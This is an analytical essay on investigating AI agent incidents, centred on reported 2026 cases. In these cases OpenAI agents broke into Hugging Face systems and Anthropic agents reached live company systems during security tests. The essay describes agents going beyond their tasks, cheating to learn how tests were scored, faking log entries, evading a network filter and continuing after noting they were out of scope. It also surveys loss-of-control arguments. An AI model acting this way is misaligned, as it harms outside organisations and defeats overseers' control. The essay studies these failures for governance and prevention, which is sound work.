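On 30 July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its agents had also reached real companies' systems during security tests. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which agents had entered the live systems of three organisations. An outside company ran the test environment. The agents' instructions described it as a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected. In at least one case, a model continued its task after writing in its reasoning that it had probably reached a real system.

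Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 runs would include no such runs about two times in three. The figure is a poor guide to how often agents behave this way because the error may not have been present in every run. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent could have reached the outside world.

The table sets these two incidents beside the three road accidents.

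| Incident | Who noticed | When the public learned | Who investigated, and with what access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | Operator and police, at once | Within a day | NTSB, with legal powers and the car's log |
| Tesla, April 2019 | Police, at once | Crash at once; missing file through the lawsuit | Police; the plaintiffs' experts, through court orders and the car's chip |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Cruise's staff, within hours | Crash at once; dragging three weeks later | State and federal regulators; a law firm that Cruise hired; prosecutors |
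| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI on 19 and 20 July | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | OpenAI and its advisers; METR and Redwood Research, for six days by invitation |
| Anthropic's agents, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in a review of its test runs | 30 July | Anthropic; then METR, at its request |

Cruise, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have kept quiet longer about what outsiders could not see. By their own accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed it within days of understanding what had happened. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of its count of six.

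### What investigators could reconstruct from the logs

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI (2026) announced the arrangement in an update to its first statement. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at the company's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them computing credits worth about $400,000.

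The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning. By matching the two, they could trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it. They established that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model and that the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. They dated the main stages to the day and found that many agents, before joining the attack, had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

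Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data, but METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test was scored. Most already had the answers, but in their reasoning they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's August account combines both explanations. The difference matters for prevention because hiding answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

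METR reported several gaps in the records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, so they could not show how agents behaved when they did not join in. The investigators objected, and OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from every agent whose record mentioned the shared messages. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

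To see how much was still missing, METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the messages. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim. Even if all 100 had come from agents in the transcripts, by the rule of three up to 3 per cent of the roughly 63,000 messages, or about 1,900, could have come from agents METR had never seen. Many transcripts also had small gaps, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did with the messages.

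About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had faked as an experiment, so that the log listed one command when the agent had run another. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious. It found no agent that had successfully deleted or rewritten its log afterwards, but could not rule this out, because agents had gained control of more of OpenAI's systems by the time the company copied the messages on 20 July.

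The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments, too many for three researchers to read. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The resulting analysis ran to more than a thousand pages and contained errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. One summary described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

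The investigators could not run the main research model because, after the incident, OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented a test like the Comet test at Farnborough, where engineers reproduced the failure in a second aircraft. OpenAI instead studied the model's training records and suggested two causes. Training had rewarded the model for breaking out of some earlier tasks. It had also taught some agents to work together, which may have spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. METR did not have the remit to check either explanation.

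### The terms of an invitation

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and agreed on seven questions with them, one of which it had added. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed start as 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it read came from the shorter period. The agreement did not cover the messages in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's safeguards and response, or whether similar incidents had happened before.

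OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. A private version contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them, and METR paraphrased others. METR had the right to say whether the cuts affected its conclusions, and stated that they did not, except where noted.

A similar arrangement gave less protection in November, when METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study was not an incident inquiry, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers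 can see METR's main conclusions and a list of what is missing, but they cannot judge whether the evidence supports those conclusions.

METR wrote that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the fear of discouraging them from inviting outsiders had influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, but not its main findings. An air safety investigator has less reason for this fear, because a manufacturer cannot refuse the next investigation. But METR and Redwood were at OpenAI's offices less than three weeks after the attack, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. A public body might have taken longer to find staff who could interpret the records.

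### System, context and cognition

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes organising investigations of agent incidents around three groups of causes. The grouping draws on accident research in aviation and medicine, which treats an operator's mistake as the last step in a longer chain.

System factors come from how a developer built the agent, and include its training data and reward feedback, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, more access than the agent needed, or a web page containing hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent then did, such as missing or misunderstanding a piece of information, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. Ezell and his co-authors use "cognitive" to sort observable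 behaviour, and do not claim that agents think as people do.

In the Hugging Face case, the system factors would include training that had rewarded breaking out of tasks. The contextual factors included messages from other agents, some of which read like orders, and tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages. The cognitive errors included a false conclusion about the scoring and, more seriously, the decision to continue after noting that the attack was out of scope.

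A different remedy might suit each group. A developer could change the training, let agents report that a task is impossible, or stop an agent when its reasoning mentions leaving the task. The groups overlap, as the proposal acknowledges. For example, a badly chosen reward is part of the system but also defines the task.

A model's written reasoning can give investigators unusually direct evidence, but it needs more careful interpretation than other evidence. OpenAI's models have written down plans to cheat before carrying them out. However, research has found that a model's stated reasoning does not always match what produced its answer. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating but stop writing about it.

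The framework covers the company's role less well. A developer's choice of bad training data counts as a system factor, but the gap between the team that saw the messages in May and the people who repaired the service in July fits none of the three groups well. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) propose that developers also preserve records of who approved a change, which risks managers had accepted and how staff could pass a concern upwards. Investigators of Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX learned more from documents like these than from instruments.

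Investigators cannot examine records that have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a set period, extend that period after an incident, and keep a history of changes to each model. When they wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Shorter retention protects users' privacy, but if a pattern takes three months to emerge, the earliest records may already be gone.

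### Counting incidents

Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents, compiled mostly from press reports and disclosures by researchers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records involving agents from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them, an agent built on a generative model itself took the action, and 81 of these incidents (24 per cent) harmed someone.

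The 24 per cent figure depends on the mixture of reports in the registry. Security researchers usually report a weakness before anyone exploits it, and only two of 199 such reports involved real harm. Accidents without an attacker get into the registry mostly because they have done damage, as 87 of 92 had. Removing the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the figure to 40 per cent. It is therefore not a one-in-four chance that an agent's failure does harm. The registry also omits the millions of uneventful tasks needed to calculate a failure rate, and Kumar and colleagues do not offer one.

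The registry is more useful for checking what tests leave out. One widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents assumes an attacker in every case, yet 92 of the registry's records are accidents with no attacker. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. Passing all 1,054 tests would not show a developer whether its agent might do the same.

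### Who must report, and what counts

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents mostly wait for someone to be hurt. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It defines these as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The definition excludes near misses. Article 73 gives providers two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 to report most other incidents. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so these deadlines will have little effect before then.

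A separate duty already covers the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, gives developers of these models five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The break-in at Hugging Face appears to be such a breach. But most of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI never released, and it is debatable how far a law about products on the European market applies to such a model.

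California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law aimed at incidents with the most advanced models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury.

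The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents faked log entries during a test of hacking, not deception, so the incident may meet the first condition. A lawyer for the company could reasonably argue that small experiments with logs did not materially increase catastrophic risk. No court has interpreted that phrase, so it is unclear whether the most serious agent incident so far was reportable in California. The public may not find out, because the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

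New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early version covered harm to 100 or more people or a billion dollars in damage. The final law adopts California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

Congress has considered less. A 2024 House bill would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology add AI flaws to its public database of software vulnerabilities and study voluntary incident reports. It lapsed at the end of that Congress. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for evaluation, including an estimate of the likelihood of losing control of them. Their bill is closer to an approval system than a duty to report.

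*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends two ways of reporting AI incidents. Public disclosure would be compulsory for severe incidents, as it already is for serious cyberattacks on listed American companies. Lesser incidents would be reported anonymously to a voluntary database at NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots and air traffic controllers. Many of the paper's authors work for insurers, which cannot set prices without loss data, so the industry would benefit from the information it is asking governments to collect. The voluntary database would still fill a gap, since Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for reporting near misses with AI.

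A near-miss system would need a workable definition of a near miss. The NTSB used distances between aircraft at Washington. An AI developer might count every run in which an agent reached a system outside its task, even if it did nothing there. Anthropic's six runs would qualify, as would the internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

### Proposals for an investigation board

In 2016, two years before the Uber accident, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. The case for one has since become more concrete. The NTSB could investigate Uber because a car had killed someone on a public road. No equivalent body has the right to enter an AI company's offices after its AI agents break into another company's computers, and the police look for crimes rather than engineering flaws.

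In July 2026, The Decoder reports, METR set out what an independent investigation of agent misbehaviour should cover. It would first establish basic facts, such as which models were involved, what safeguards were on, and whether agents deceived people or worked together. It would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's remedy was likely to work. METR thought this might take weeks or months, and suggested a quicker first report on the facts, like the 30-day preliminary report after an air crash. METR's own investigation at OpenAI covered most of the basic facts, but neither the cause nor the remedy.

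METR's version depends on companies' consent. A board with legal powers could choose its own questions and dates, require a company to preserve logs and models, and publish without the company's permission. It would also create problems that aviation investigators seldom face, because the most useful evidence about training is commercially valuable and a detailed account of how agents got into a company's network could help someone repeat the intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons to withhold some of what METR saw, but at present they decide how much to withhold.

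The United States has already tried a board of this kind for cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, included members from government and industry but could not issue subpoenas. It still produced a severe report in 2024, which concluded that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's e-mail service had been preventable. Microsoft cooperated, perhaps because federal agencies were both its victims and its customers. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating an intrusion into American telephone companies. Congress had never written the board into law, as it has the NTSB. A board for AI would also need a basis in law if it had to investigate a company that did not want to be investigated.

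## Learning from accidents when an AI failure could be irreversible

In all the earlier cases, people survived who could examine the recorder, valve or files and then change the product. Some researchers think that a failure of a very capable AI system might leave nobody able to do this. Such a failure would be irreversible, meaning that the people affected could no longer correct the system or repair the harm. A plane crash is irreversible for the passengers and their families, but engineers can still fix the other aircraft.

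### What learning from an accident requires

| Condition | Earlier case | How an AI failure could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors can act | Britain withdrew the Comet and wore out another one in a tank | The failure kills or overpowers the people who would respond |
| The harm has limits | Each 737 MAX crash destroyed one aircraft | Copies of a model go on doing damage on many computers |
| Evidence survives | Sperry Drilling's data reached shore from the Deepwater Horizon, while Transocean's records sank | A system deletes or rewrites the log of its own actions |
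| Later cases resemble the first | Old Takata inflators that burst in a laboratory revealed the danger in others of the same kind | The next model has new abilities and fails in a new way |
| Somebody can withdraw the product | Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, but nobody has a list of the cars with DTN inflators | Copies are beyond the developer's reach |

The last condition already fails for some AI systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so the developer cannot recall the old model even after releasing a better one. The fourth condition also holds only weakly, because developers replace their models within months, while airlines still fly planes from the same family as the Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof in 1988.

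### Hazards that do not allow trial and error

Political scientists studied this problem in pollution and nuclear power before anyone applied it to AI. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) accept that people usually manage complicated problems by trying something and correcting the errors they notice, but they list four features of some environmental hazards that interfere with this. One trial may expose billions of people. The damage may last for centuries, as when chemicals contaminate an underground water supply. Evidence may come late, and for the pesticide DDT it took about 25 years to become persuasive. There may be too many possible sources to watch, such as the 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use in the United States.

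In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguishes endurable risks, which victims can recover from or cope with, from terminal ones, which destroy or permanently cripple them. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole. He argues that people's attitudes to danger come from long experience of hazards such as car accidents, epidemics and the Bhopal chemical leak, which happened many times or left most of the world intact. Nobody could learn from an existential disaster in that way, so he concludes that people would have to foresee it. In one of his examples, a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

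Bostrom considers the atomic bomb test of July 1945 the first existential risk that people created, because some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Ignition was in fact impossible, but he counts the test as a risk because they had to decide using what they knew at the time. The physicists correctly calculated beforehand that the reaction would die out, using a theory of nuclear reactions that they had already tested in the laboratory. AI developers have no theory of similar quality that predicts how a trained model will behave once it has more power.

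### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this reasoning to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. Engineers can experiment on weaker systems for as long as they like, but the first system able to defeat every attempt to correct it would have to be safe already.

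Yudkowsky restated the point in a 2026 post, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness Upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He compares the problem with space probes, which engineers test thoroughly on Earth but cannot repair by hand after launch. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a faulty command that moved its antenna, and so lost the only means of sending a correction. In 1993 it lost contact with its Mars Observer probe, probably because propellant vapour had leaked through valves during the 11-month flight, where no sensor could detect it. NASA could build other probes, but Yudkowsky worries that humanity would not get a second attempt at ASI.

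Critics reply that AI developers will have had plenty of practice by then. The discussion under the post quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects people to learn a lot about controlling AI from "experiments and trial and error". It also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who notes that people can learn from non-existential failures, for instance by catching an AI system that tries to take over and fails. Another critic suggests that systems may start trying to deceive people before they can do it well.

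Yudkowsky's defenders say that he never denied any of this. In their view, the dispute is about whether people will learn enough from weaker systems, and the critics have addressed only whether people will learn anything. One defender compares this to telling a painter who wonders whether sales will cover the rent that sales bring in money. Both sides therefore seem to agree that the main question is how well lessons from weaker systems transfer to stronger ones. As another participant complains, the post contains nothing that would settle how much people will learn.

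Another comment describes the problem as a race between how fast a system goes wrong and how fast people can notice and correct it. With an approaching asteroid, people have a deadline, but they get several tries if there is time to launch one interceptor, see what it does and launch another. By this reasoning, developers who could slow down a failing system would gain more attempts to fix it, even if they could not make it safe the first time.

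Others reject the premise. In *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of telling a story that no observation could refute. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. Kraus (2025) takes a more moderate view in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force, because a quiet year is not evidence for or against a theory that predicts no disaster until the final one. But researchers can test part of the theory by checking whether a safety method that works on one generation of models still works on the next.

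### Releasing systems in steps

OpenAI has defended gradual deployment as the way to get those lessons. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, it argued that releasing a series of increasingly capable systems would give governments and the public time to adapt and let the company correct mistakes while the stakes were lower. It added that it might change this policy if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. In a 2025 statement on safety, it contrasted this approach with its 2019 decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2. It reasoned that if dangerous abilities arrived in one jump, developers could prepare only by treating harmless systems with exaggerated caution, whereas if they arrive continuously, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

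The argument for gradual deployment depends on how large the steps are and on whether the danger first appears at public release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released, so the millions of people using its public models could not have reported how that model behaved. OpenAI could reply that the failure still happened early enough for people to recover, which is the purpose of gradual deployment. But then the argument also has to cover systems that a company uses only internally, where far fewer people are watching.

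### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a single AI failure could be so decisive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly would be switched off long before anyone gave it control of a factory. A system might behave well only until it has power, but they consider this an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect the deception.

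"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research might show this. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before better measurements all but ruled out an impact. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the paper's argument, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's path from a safe distance, while developers may not be able to find out what an AI system would do with more power until it has that power.

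Because the probabilities are so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. They favour measures that would help whichever side is right, including early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because protection that relies on a single barrier can fail all at once. But they concede that some of their other proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

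*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that they jump from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI resembles past technologies. Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, a new kind of failure could still appear in one system. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), accepts that the transition will not be smooth by default and that governments have done little to build resilience. It still prefers resilience to licensing, because openly published models are only months behind the best closed ones, so enforcing a ban would require ever wider controls.

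### The cost of trial without error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general case against waiting for proof of safety. He argued that societies usually become safer by taking small risks, making mistakes and recovering in better shape. He called the alternative "trial without error", a rule that nobody may introduce a technology until they have solved the problems it might cause. Such a rule prevents the harm people can imagine, but it also prevents benefits, including safety benefits, that they could discover only through use.

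Airbags illustrate his point. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags have saved tens of thousands of American lives, while Takata's inflators have killed 28 people in the United States. If regulators had banned airbags until manufacturers could prove that none would ever rupture, many more people would have died. But this reasoning works because a ruptured inflator can kill only the people in one car.

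Wildavsky allowed for exceptions. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. According to the sociologist James Short's review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), the later book favors anticipation only when people can predict the change well and know what to do about it. An irreversible AI failure would call for anticipation by the first standard but not by the second, because nobody can predict it well or knows how to prevent it.

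Short also thought that Wildavsky gave trial and error too much credit. He argued that governments had discovered many hazards by monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation, and that basic science could replace some of the trials. He added that the people who suffer from an error are often not those who gain from the experiment.

Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators had often taken a course between banning trials and waiting for errors. They limited the possible damage, assumed the worst at first, and tested deliberately to reduce their uncertainty. Research on recombinant DNA, which splices genes from one organism into another, followed this pattern in the 1970s. Scientists began under strict containment rules, which the authorities relaxed as thousands of experiments passed without any known harm to health. An AI developer could similarly begin with an isolated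 system and widen its access in stages, but this depends on the isolation working, and at OpenAI in July 2026 it failed.

### An illustration: which comes first

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. It is an illustration with invented figures, and does not estimate the real risk.

Suppose that AI systems fail from time to time, and that a share q of the failures is irreversible. Each of the others leads to a real fix with probability r. A failure can then have three results. It is irreversible with probability q, it brings a fix with probability (1 − q)r, or it changes nothing and people wait for the next one. Only the first two end the sequence, so the chance that the fix comes first is its share of their total:

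P = (1 − q)r / [q + (1 − q)r]

If q is 0.01 and r is 0.1, P is 0.099/0.109, or 91 per cent. If q is 0.1 and r is still 0.1, P falls to 0.09/0.19, or 47 per cent.

| Share of failures that are irreversible | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.01 | 66% | 91% | 98% |
| q = 0.1 | 15% | 47% | 82% |

When q is small, the odds in favour of the fix are roughly r to q. Improving investigation by some factor therefore helps as much as making irreversible failures rarer by the same factor. But one fix may not be enough. If systems had five separate flaws, each needing its own fix, the 91 per cent would fall to 0.91⁵, or about 62 per cent, and the 47 per cent would fall to about 2 per cent.

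Past incidents provide little information about q. The registry of agent incidents described earlier has 336 cases in which an agent built on a generative model took the action. If none of them was irreversible, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.9 per cent for q. That limit applies only to failures like those in the registry, by systems like those of 2022 to 2026.

### Where the illustration breaks down

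The model treats q and r as constants, although both may change as systems become more capable. Large failures may also differ in kind from small ones. Developers catch a weak system misbehaving and learn to correct the misbehaviour they can see, but a stronger system might misbehave only where developers cannot see it. A repair could also make things worse, as when penalising an AI system for writing about cheating removes the warning sign while the cheating continues.

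The model also assumes that failures come one at a time. A false MCAS activation needed a faulty sensor on a particular aircraft, so the fleet's shared software did not bring down every 737 MAX at once. Copies of an AI model may be more likely to fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and the chance of all failing together is negligible. If instead the copies fail only when a single trigger, such as a message that spreads between agents, affects every copy, all 1,000 fail on the same day about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second there is a nearly 50% chance of going two years without a failure, which an operator could easily mistake for proof of safety.

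Wildavsky thought redundancy made systems safer by dividing the risk, but Short stresses that this works only if a part and its backup fail independently. A copy of a model that monitors other copies may share their blind spots, so it may not be an independent backup.

Finally, investigators need time. The second 737 MAX crash happened 19 weeks after the first, before Boeing had finished the new software. If AI failures came faster than anyone could investigate them, the effective r would be lower than the quality of each investigation suggests.

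### Warning shots and the incidents of 2026

A warning shot is a failure serious enough to reveal a danger and small enough to recover from. Many people who expect AI to become dangerous hope that a warning shot will persuade companies and governments to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of a race between developers to argue that it would not.

A simplified model shows why a warning shot, an accident that alerts people to the danger, might not slow a race between AI companies. Let V be the value of winning the race, D the harm to everyone from a disaster, and p the chance that the winner's system causes one. The winner expects V − pD and the loser expects −pD, so the advantage of winning is V. A warning shot that makes everyone think D is larger doesn't change that advantage. If a company also believes that its own system is safer than its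 rival's, a larger D gives it more reason to hurry, since it thinks a disaster is less likely if it wins. To slow the race, the warning would have to change the companies' own costs, for example through liability.

The cancellation holds only if someone is certain to build the system. A company that expected its rivals to stop too would have to weigh D in full.

OpenAI slowed down after the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its newest models for release, Axios reported. Its statement *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had given its highest risk rating for cybersecurity. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and released new models in September.

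On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run, paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A week later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model.

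These responses are better than the theory predicts, but they fit it in one respect. The agents had attacked OpenAI's own network, so the company was suffering harm that its rivals were not. It also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. Twice, after the service crash on 4 July and after the August pause, it repaired what it had found and resumed, and within weeks agents had got out again. Each repair may have closed one gap without changing the models' tendency to look for others, much as Takata's early recalls each covered one batch. Two cases are too few to measure r. Even if neither repair was a real fix, that would be compatible with any r up to about 78 per cent.

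Governments did less. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord was voluntary and had no legal force, according to the Associated Press. The main American laws on reporting AI incidents had already been written by July.

An accident can also serve as a warning only if people learn about it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites two other incidents that came to light only later, a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It argues that regulators should interpret the European rules according to their purpose, or similar incidents may go unreported.

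### Substitutes for accidents

In most of the earlier cases, an accident gave outsiders the reason, and often the right, to read files that already held evidence of the flaw. A commenter on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness Upon ASI* claims that the same was true of Chernobyl. At least two people had reportedly calculated, in classified reports, how that type of reactor could explode, but officials thought the technical fix too expensive and relied on operating manuals instead. The comment gives no source, though Soviet engineers are known to have noticed a related fault during tests at another plant in 1983. If an AI failure were irreversible, outsiders would need to read such files beforehand, because nobody would be able to read them afterwards.

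**Near-miss reports** would be the most helpful measure if the illustration above is roughly right, because a near miss can lead to a fix without any risk of being the irreversible failure. Suppose ten near misses come before each real failure, and each investigation has a 0.1 chance of leading to a fix. The chance that at least one of the ten leads to a fix is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With q at 0.1, the chance that a fix comes before an irreversible failure would rise from 47 per cent to about 95. This assumes that companies investigate near misses as thoroughly as accidents, although the experiments with NASA staff suggest that people tend to find near misses reassuring. It also assumes that the near misses have the same causes as the irreversible failure.

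Automatic monitoring would miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the failures. They also note that signs of one incident may be spread across a developer, a cloud provider and the companies that use the model, as they were when Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. A reporting system would therefore need to combine reports from all these organisations.

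Outside evaluators can look for flaws before a model is released. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, where they would see unreleased models that public testing misses. But Boeing's authorised representatives also worked inside the company, and those who saw the ten-second simulator result did not tell the FAA. Evaluators whom the company can ask to leave are in a similar position unless a law protects their access and gives someone the power to act on what they find. Testing can also be dangerous, since agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI reached real systems during tests.

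**Safety cases** shift the burden of proof to the operator, who has to present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. A regulator can reject it. Britain required safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed them for AI in 2024, with arguments that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it can be trusted not to try. The first argument is the easiest to check, but it will stop holding as systems become more capable.

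A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger, partly because those involved widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe.

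**Whistleblower protection** matters most when people know of a flaw and have accepted or concealed it. Dan Applegate at Convair, Roger Boisjoly at Morton Thiokol and Bob Schubert at Takata all sent written warnings to superiors in their own companies. California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. That may leave out the kind of security engineer who repaired OpenAI's crashed service in July. Even a well-protected employee can report only what somebody has noticed, and the person who noticed the agents' messages in May would have had to recognise them as a danger.
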